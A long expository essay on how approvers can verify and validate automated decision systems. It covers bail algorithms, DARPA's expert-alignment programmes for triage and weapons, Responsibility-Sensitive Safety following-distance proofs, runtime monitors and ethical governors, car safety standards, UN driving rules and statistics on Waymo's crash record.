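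The Wisconsin result does not refute the New York one, because the Public Safety Assessment is much simpler than the algorithm Kleinberg and colleagues trained. In another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An approver can conclude that software sometimes predicts missed court dates better than judges, but that each tool needs its own trial.

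A search system allows a similar trial. Police could also search some people at random to find out how many offenders the system misses, but this would be expensive and intrusive. If one person in 1,000 carries a weapon, 3,000 random searches would find about three people with weapons. A weapon system is much harder to test, because nobody can assign targets at random to strict and lenient commanders and then check what the survivors did, and the enemy would change its behaviour during the trial.

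Even with perfect predictions, someone still has to decide what to do. *Judging facts, judging norms* found that models trained on people's answers to factual questions, such as whether a dog looks aggressive, produced different results from models trained on people's judgements of whether the dog broke a housing rule. People tended to be more lenient when they judged the rule directly. In this sense, a forecast that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court is factual, but whether to jail him for it is a judgement. Similarly, a commander with a forecast of six civilian deaths still has to decide whether to attack.

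### Scoring a machine by its likeness to experts

In 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a programme called In the Moment for decisions that have no right answer. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) contrasts these decisions with driving. Traffic signs and stable rules of the road define right and wrong responses for a car, so engineers can assign a fixed value to each risk in the simulator that trains it. In combat, conditions and the commander's intent change from one scenario to the next, and two experienced leaders may make different decisions in the same situation. An official told that weapons are like cars can cite DARPA for the opposite view.

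DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research proposals on deciding which battlefield casualties to treat first, takes its substitute for ground truth from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of a tumour lies, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines drawn by experts. If the program's outlines fall inside that range over many trials, the researchers consider it comparable to a human. The stated aim of ITM is software that can make triage decisions without human supervision.

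The procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers choose attributes that affect how people decide, such as willingness to take risks.
2. A small pool of trusted experts, perhaps three to five, answers questions that force a choice between a few options.
3. The researchers convert each expert's answers into a position on a scale for each attribute. Together these positions form a distribution.
4. The algorithm answers the same questions and receives a position too.
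5. An alignment score, nominally from 0 to 1, measures how close the algorithm is to the experts.

Suppose three experts have risk tolerances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. An algorithm at 0.25 resembles two of them and scores well, while one at the average, 0.43, resembles none of them. DARPA asked researchers to handle such splits, and for the first phase wanted algorithms that could match the largest cluster of experts. That would leave out the third expert, although nothing in the procedure shows that he is wrong. A small pool can also miss a view altogether. If 20 percent of qualified medics hold a view, a random pool of five will include none of them 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

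For the second phase, DARPA wanted software that could match a single person, such as the surgeon who commands a field hospital and would answer for its decisions. Turek (2024), who managed the programme, explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that it defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision, and that it looks at human attributes rather than the error rates engineers would usually use.

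Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes how one contractor built such a system. A large language model scores each option on the chosen attributes, and a separate statistical procedure selects the option that best fits the target person. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method of this kind, in which the model receives a few scored examples and rates the candidate responses by comparison. Like the driving planner, the system scores options and selects one, but it uses a target profile instead of an engineer's weights. According to Kitware, the second phase moved to cybersecurity, although DARPA had planned to study mass-casualty events.

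In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether people trust a system that decides as they do. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant answered questions that measured attributes such as how strongly they favoured members of their own unit. They then saw decisions by a system matched to their own attributes, a system matched to very different attributes and an unadjusted baseline, and rated their trust in each.

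Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. DARPA's targets were intraclass correlations of 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second. That statistic is not interchangeable with the correlation reported above, but 0.23 is below even the 0.25 that DARPA treated as the start of a medium correlation.

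The result for delegation was much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time, meeting DARPA's target for the second phase. Each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75. But a medic who would have delegated to neither system still had to pick one, so the figure measures only which system people preferred, not whether they would delegate at all.

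### Whether agreement makes a decision right

The case for In the Moment is strongest where several answers are defensible and one person is responsible for the choice. If a surgeon must answer for a hospital's decisions, it seems fairer to give her software that follows her priorities than software that follows a distant engineer's. The score can also expose a system whose choices no expert would make.

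But people's willingness to delegate to a system that decides as they would is not evidence that it decides rightly. Suppose one medic puts members of his own unit first and another always treats the worst injured first. Each prefers the system that matches him, and the programme counts both choices as successes, although the two systems would treat the same casualties in a different order. If favouring one's own unit is wrong, matching the first medic more closely makes his system worse.

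One attribute that McVay and colleagues matched, "affiliation focus", is how much a person prioritizes patients associated with his own unit. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded receive treatment. A system that perfectly matched a medic who favors his own unit could therefore break the law. Triage does have some right answers, and a score based only on likeness to a person can miss them.

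*ALIGN* (2025) describes another case, in which a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted system chooses to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set it to favour "moral desert", it chooses the other patient first and cites his greater moral merit. This shows that the setting works. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced the dataset behind such tests. It labels each answer by the attribute the answer expresses, so "correct" in these tests means that the system followed the setting.

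The comparison with medical imaging also has a limit. A tumour has a real edge even when radiologists disagree about where it is. Their outlines scatter around that edge, so falling within their range is some evidence that an outline is accurate. If officers disagree about how many civilian deaths are excessive, there may be no right answer, and an answer near the middle of theirs would then only reflect a common opinion.

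Trust can exceed accuracy even where right answers exist. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that experts who could not correct a model's reasoning agreed with its predictions 81 percent of the time, although the model was right about 70 percent of the time. Presentation may matter too. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people who saw an answer as a graph they could inspect were more willing to delegate, but their delegation did not reliably match their trust more closely. An approver who relies on willingness to delegate could therefore end up favoring a system because its display is attractive.

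Software may also fail to adopt the values it is given. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether language models would follow an organisation's stated policy for weighing evidence, and found that the instructions partly worked in legal decisions and largely failed in credit decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models also tended to give a single firm answer about who should receive a kidney in cases where people hesitated. It recommends that such systems show several plausible answers and be able to hand the decision back. When a decision has no agreed answer, an approver can at least test whether the software reports disagreement where experts disagree.

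### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA's ASIMOV programme deals directly with autonomous weapons. DARPA (2024) announced contracts for seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, to develop measures of how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. They are building simulated scenarios and benchmarks, not weapons. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme whose rating scale would resemble the Technology Readiness Levels that engineers use to grade a technology's maturity.

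The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Choosing the standard is part of the difficulty. DARPA's *ASIMOV* defines military operational values as the principles that people consider important and that guide military personnel, and it makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. A high score would show that a weapon does what its commander wants, which is valuable, but the law of war also limits what a commander may order.

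Two studies with similar aims, though not necessarily part of ASIMOV, show what such measurements can capture. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a simulated weapon that decides whether to fire by weighing the protection of its own forces against proportionality. It derives the weights by running through many scenarios. The study assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both considerations, but there is no ground truth for those scores. Because the weights come from the scenarios, whoever writes the scenarios also influences how much a civilian life counts in the decision.

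*REBAR* (2026) tested a simulated drone in 215 set-ups at 12 levels of "ethical difficulty". The set-ups varied the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and in one example the rain setting alone determined the difficulty. These conditions affect how well the drone can see, but not how hard it is to decide whether six deaths are too many. The scale therefore measures the difficulty of perception more than the difficulty of ethical judgment.

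The drone was good at classifying objects and completed most missions, but it scored poorly on not marking targets near civilian bystanders, even at low difficulty. *REBAR* concludes that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. Testers didn't have to agree about proportionality, because the simulator records where every civilian is and they can check each marked target against a rule written in advance.

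## Verify the limits on what the machine may choose

Testers could catch the simulated drone marking targets near bystanders because someone had written a rule against it before the test. Engineers would like to go further and prove, before a system operates, that it will never break such a rule.

People seldom try to prove that a system will always choose the best option. Verification needs a written specification, and specifying "best" would require agreeing on the value of every outcome and correctly forecasting what everyone nearby will do. A limit is much easier to write down. For example, a program can check with simple arithmetic whether a proposed movement keeps a car at least 40 metres behind the one in front. The number of options also matters less when checking a limit. A planner's forecasts become more over-optimistic as it compares more candidates, but a correct test rejects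 every forbidden candidate however many there are.

A proof can also cover failures too rare for testing to reveal. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates that human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and assumes that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testers would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate that level of safety, and start again whenever engineers changed the planning software.

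### A following distance that engineers can prove safe

Three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. That duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model starts from five common-sense principles, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

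The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a formula. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes less sharply than the front car. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

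Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

1. While responding, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
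4. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The proof that this gap is enough first shows that the two cars are closest either at the start or at the end. If they ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, because it brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The proof then shows that the formula covers both cases.

The second part extends the result to a whole journey. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that the car hits nothing during this response. The car is then either at a safe distance or stationary, so the same argument applies every later time the gap becomes unsafe.

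When other vehicles are nearby, the car separately calculates the acceleration limit each one imposes and applies the strictest. Twenty vehicles therefore require only 20 calculations.

Other researchers have checked the mathematics by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to prove that cars following RSS do not collide along the length of the road. The researchers then converted their model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and derived monitors from it to measure how closely simulated cars matched the model, because the proof applies only to cars that move as the model describes.

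### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and a rear car that kept exactly 40.4 metres behind hits it at about 6 m/s. On a wet road where the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the safe gap grows to about 59 metres.

If engineers assumed that the front car could brake harder, the rear car would have to keep a longer gap. At the extreme, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and stay 65 metres back, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is reasonable before the calculations can begin, much as the Munich planner's engineers do when they set its weights.

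The proof also assumes that the car perceives the other vehicle correctly. Suppose its sensors overestimate the gap by 10 metres, so that it follows at 30.4 metres instead of the calculated 40.4. The program applies the rule correctly, but if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 9 metres per second. If the car mistakes a stopped van for one moving at 20 metres per second, it calculates a gap 25 metres too short. If it doesn't detect the van at all, it doesn't apply the rule.

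Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate errors of sensing from errors of planning, and the proof concerns planning. For sensing, they recommend testing against large sets of recorded driving with known right answers. This is validation, so it depends on ground truth and on whether the recordings resemble the roads the car will use. A proof reduces how much an approver must take on trust, but much of what remains is perception, which is the hardest part to specify.

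RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everybody followed the rules and the assumptions held. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it.

### Monitors that take over, and what they hand over to

Engineers can apply such a limit to a planner they don't understand by adding a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system as it operates and takes control away if it is about to break the limit. In one common arrangement, the Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple, verified controller is ready to take over.

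1. The unproven controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.
3. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
4. Once there is enough margin again, the monitor can give control back.

In the following-distance example, the simple controller might only brake in its lane. The monitor has to switch to it when the gap falls to 40 metres, because at 30 metres the brakes can no longer prevent every collision. The monitor also has to be quick, because if checking and switching add half a second to the response time, the safe gap rises from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. Engineers can make a monitor more cautious, but it will then interrupt more journeys, and each unnecessary stop creates a risk for the car behind.

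Step 3 requires a safe fallback action. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a train that fails safely by halting and waiting for somebody to take it out of service. An aircraft in flight has no fallback this simple. A weapon can hold fire before launch, but once a missile is in the air, there must be a way to divert or disarm it.

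For a car, stopping is usually safest, but where it stops matters. The United Nations rules on automated driving, which an international forum approved in June 2026, call the fallback state a "mitigated risk condition". They don't specify the end state or how to reach it. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, says the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society, points out that manufacturers don't have to report a car that reaches the fallback state in an unsafe place, and that the rules don't define an unsafe place.

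The fallback can itself cause injury. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, and engineers could have verified that the car would always do it, but the error was that the software had misjudged where the woman was.

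### Guarding the learned component or vouching for it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of justifying confidence in a system that uses machine learning. In the "dependability" approach, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which they can verify by conventional means. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they try to justify confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing, internal restrictions and automated examination.

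They define assurance as a justified claim that harmful failures will stay below some limit, such as one in a million uses. For critical systems such as aircraft controls, the usual limit is closer to one in a billion. Testing alone cannot justify such a claim, so engineers also need to understand how the system works inside. Developers produce neural networks by experimenting on examples, and nobody yet understands the resulting networks in that way. They favour guards because a good guard lets an approver assume little about the network. Engineers used a similar approach for years when they had to put bought-in software of uncertain origin into critical systems.

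The main objection is that guards for a self-driving car need to know where the other vehicles are, and finding them takes machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that such systems need both approaches. They suggest building guards in layers. An outer guard may use some machine learning, but simpler or different systems check it in turn, and the last layer is conventional engineering. They also suggest dividing the operating conditions into much smaller sets, which makes each perception task narrower.

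Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 decisions, and a guard misses one dangerous movement in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in 100 million decisions. But if both use the same camera, and glare hides a pedestrian from both of them in one decision in 100,000, the rate is at least a thousand times higher. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one death in a billion hours. That argument depends on the subsystems failing independently, but heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser scanner together.

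Guarding each component can also miss failures that arise between components. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the British Post Office's Horizon scandal as cases in which people had drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly. They also cite Jatho and colleagues, whose hazard analysis of a face recognition system used in criminal justice found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used it. Even if an engineer proves that a face search never returns a match below its threshold, a detective could still treat the top match as an identification.

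### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a safeguard for armed robots in a 2007 technical report and developed it in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires.

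1. The governor converts sensor data and information about the mission into statements, such as that the target is an enemy vehicle or that a hospital stands nearby.
2. It checks the proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders for the mission require the attack. If they don't, the weapon stays off.
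4. It searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for a combination that would disable the target while keeping expected civilian harm acceptable for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it doesn't fire.

In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds a group of enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery is a protected place.

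Engineers can verify much of this. They can prove that the firing signal stays off unless every condition holds, whatever commands the rest of the robot sends. They can also verify limits on area, duration and the number of shots, provided the weapon can determine its location. An enemy can prevent that by jamming or faking satellite navigation signals. The cemetery rule is this kind of limit, because it compares the target's coordinates with places on a map.

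Whether a person is a civilian can be one of the conditions on the list, but the logic can test only the answer that the sensors and classifier supply. The weapon that scanned 10,000 people in the earlier example would misclassify about 100 civilians as combatants and pass those errors to its governor. If nothing else prohibited the attacks, even a perfectly verified governor could approve all of them.

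Distance also depends on sensors, but a tester can measure their error with a second instrument. If the car's sensors are wrong by at most 2 metres in the approved conditions, adding 2 metres to the required gap makes the proof hold again. Civilian status, however, is a legal category that depends on whether a person belongs to an armed force or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Two men with rifles can look identical when one is a fighter and the other is guarding his goats, and a fighter who surrenders becomes protected without changing his clothes. No instrument measures these legal distinctions, so a tester can't find a largest error and add a margin to cover it.

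The nearest substitute is to require more confidence from the classifier before it labels someone a combatant. This reduces false positives in conditions like those of the test, but the confidence score comes from the same learned component that makes the errors. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds a legal margin by requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but a governor can enforce that rule only when the classifier's output indicates doubt. For the fourth step, there is also no agreed limit on acceptable civilian harm, so engineers can verify only that the program applies the number someone gave it.

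Arkin responds that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life, so designers can make it wait for stronger evidence than a frightened soldier would. That is a good reason to prefer a cautious machine to a hasty one, but it doesn't help engineers verify the machine's classifications. They have a better chance when measurable properties define the target, as direction and speed do for Iron Dome.

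### What the car standards require

Car makers organise this work using several standards, each covering a different source of danger. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a loose connection in the brake controller or a software bug. It grades hazards by severity and requires engineers to trace every safety requirement through design and testing. A vehicle can meet the standard and still have a planner that makes bad decisions even when every part works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained in 2017 that no standard covered such decisions.

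ISO 21448, which came later, addresses dangers that arise even when a system works as designed, such as a camera that can't pick out a pale lorry against a bright sky. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that all three still focus mainly on the vehicle and too little on its effect on traffic. For example, a car that brakes hard for a good reason may cause the car behind to hit it. They propose that outside testers assess the car without examining its internal workings, first giving it something like a driving test and then measuring its crash rate in simulated traffic.

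UL 4600 asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will not run into the vehicle ahead on a dry motorway at up to 20 metres per second. The argument might be that the car keeps the RSS distance, detects the vehicles ahead and can always brake at 4 m/s². The evidence would be the proof, along with tests of the sensors and brakes. An assessor can challenge each part, and will probably spend longest on the sensors.

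The standard does not set an acceptable crash rate, and the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and challenge it. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft with a completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves open |
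|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from faulty hardware and software | Bad decisions by a system without faults |
| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards from the limits of a system that works as designed | How safe is safe enough and, according to Liu and colleagues, much of the effect on other traffic |
| UL 4600 | A safety case covering the whole vehicle | The acceptable level of risk |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case, audited safety management, credible tests, and monitoring after sale | Numerical performance limits and the details of the fallback |

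The UN regulation would give the safety case legal force in many countries. It covers systems that do all the driving within defined operating conditions, including those that expect a person to take over when asked. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the car must record safety data and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting the car's performance on the road.

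As of late 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on the same day in June. Countries belonging to a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for a binding version, under which a car approved in one country can be sold in the others. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals.

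The binding version then went to governments as draft Regulation No. 185. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object within six months. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month.

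The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, leaves more to each government. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says that countries should start a process to adopt some or all of it, and that a country that decides it can't do so must give its reasons in writing. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't write it into law. China has published its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

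The rules give an approver few numerical pass marks. The draft that Sidley examined requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This resembles RSS in its concern with cause, but the draft has no formula like the one RSS uses for following distance. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer must also define and defend the comparison with a careful driver. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not rank any method of doing so above the others.

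This flexibility is useful because fixed tests encourage manufacturers to design for the tests, and a rule written around one technology soon goes out of date. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has pointed out that the regulation lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and Japan has raised the problem of cars in which a single neural network does everything from perception to steering. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a car's decision or find out why it crashed. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

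### When nobody can list the options

These methods work best when a few measurable quantities describe every option. A car has more possible paths than anyone could examine, but a gap, two speeds, a response time and three rates of acceleration are enough to decide whether its following distance is safe. No such set of quantities describes the options of general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks by writing messages, running programs and using websites. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an agent could write 10²⁰⁰ different 50-word instructions. The larger difficulty is that the same instruction can be harmless in one place and destructive in another. For example, deleting a folder might remove old copies or destroy the evidence in a criminal case.

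Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard needs well-defined safety requirements to detect when something has gone wrong. For general-purpose systems, they therefore put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They add that resilience doesn't help when a failure is irreversible, such as a wrongful killing. Developers can instead tell an agent to stay within the scope of its task, but whether an action is within scope is no easier to measure than whether a person is a civilian.

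Engineers can still limit the tools the agent has. If police want an agent to look for patterns in burglary reports, they can give it a copy of the reports, no connection to the internet and no way to alter the originals. Engineers can check those limits without predicting what the agent will write. If the police later let it send emails, somebody has to specify which emails it must never send, and a filter that blocks named addresses will not stop a false accusation sent to a permitted address.

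## Validate performance: what the driving record shows

Even when a car's braking rule has been verified, its sensors can still miss the vehicle ahead. To find out how often they do, somebody has to let the car drive and count what goes wrong. This takes an enormous number of miles because serious crashes are rare, even among human drivers.

### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose that a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, and that every mile carries the same risk whatever happened before. The probability that it completes n miles without a fatal crash is e^(−λn). If n is large enough to bring that probability down to 5 percent, and the car still completes the distance without a fatal crash, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below λ. For any level of confidence C, the distance needed is

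n = −ln(1 − C)/λ

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles for human driving in the United States. At 95% confidence (C = 0.95), −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car needs to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. The required distance rises to 435 million miles if one death occurs along the way, and to 578 million if two do.

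The formula works for any repeated trial. To be 95 percent confident that its software returns an innocent person in fewer than one search in 1,000, a police force needs to run about 3,000 realistic test searches without that error.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is no worse than people. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer, because chance can change the count by as much as the improvement does. Suppose that human drivers would cause E deaths over some distance and that the car is 20 percent safer. It will cause 0.8E deaths on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.8E). For 95 percent confidence, the difference of 0.2E has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

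0.2E = 1.645 × √(0.8E)

This gives E = 54 deaths, which human drivers would cause in about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the same figure to RAND. Even then, the tester has only about an even chance of success, because the car's count will be above its average about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent means replacing 1.645 with 2.49, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles. Detecting a 10 percent improvement with the same chance would take about 51 billion miles.

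In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that a developer's cars were safe before their release. That is still true of a new system, but Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

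| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Fewer crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 55 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 357 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 841 | 82% |

Waymo's summary gives only the last two columns, but the others can be calculated from them. Before rounding, the reduction in serious-injury crashes is 94.82 percent, or 55 fewer crashes than expected. The expected number is therefore 55/0.9482 = 58, and the actual number is 58 − 55 = 3.

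Luck could have made a count as small as 3 lower than the true average. At 95 percent confidence, that average could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of 3 or fewer such crashes would be less than one in a billion billion. Luck therefore can't explain the result, though a flaw in the comparison still could. For instance, Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" when it can't get one. Three more serious cases among the unknowns would lower the reduction to 90 percent.

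Figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Even if the cars were no safer than people, there would be about a 15 percent chance that they would have none.

Deaths are too rare for the record to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, their true rate could be as high as 1.10 at 95 percent confidence. With one death, that upper limit would be 1.75. Because deaths are so rare, Waymo counts them with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. The national rate is also only a rough guide, because it covers motorways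 and country roads as well as city streets.

If the cars actually reduce deaths by 80 percent, about 580 million miles of driving would give a good chance of showing that their death rate is lower than the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, reaching that total would take roughly another year and a half. In the meantime, Waymo points to its simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

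### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The comparison depends as much on the human figure as on Waymo's own. Waymo's researchers calculate it in four steps.

1. They take police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
3. For the "any injury" figure, they add an allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police.
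4. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

The second step is to count human crashes per car, as Waymo counts its own. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash only once would make the human crash rate look 44 percent lower than it is.

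The allowance in the third step is based on a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this allowance, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If some of those crashes also go unreported, Waymo's advantage is larger than it claims.

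Weighting by area can change the benchmark a great deal. Suppose drivers have 5 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 1 in the suburbs. Residents who do 20 percent of their driving in the centre would average 1.8, but equally safe drivers who did 80 percent there would average 4.2. The actual human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

Waymo cannot adjust for higher crash rates late at night because the human mileage figures are annual averages, which nobody can match to the hours when robotaxis operate. The benchmark also describes the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, and an approver may want to set a higher standard.

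Another complaint is that robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent.

### Who does the counting

Waymo runs the cars, chooses the methods and publishes the results, so it has an interest in a good outcome. But American regulators require it to report its crashes, including minor ones. It also publishes the case numbers and the mileage so that others can repeat the calculation, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals.

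The federal database still consists of companies' own reports, and a company can leave things out. After the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, the company showed regulators a video of the other driver hitting her first but did not mention the dragging. Cruise admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2026) uses the case to argue that a company's trustworthiness is the best available guide to the safety of its technology.

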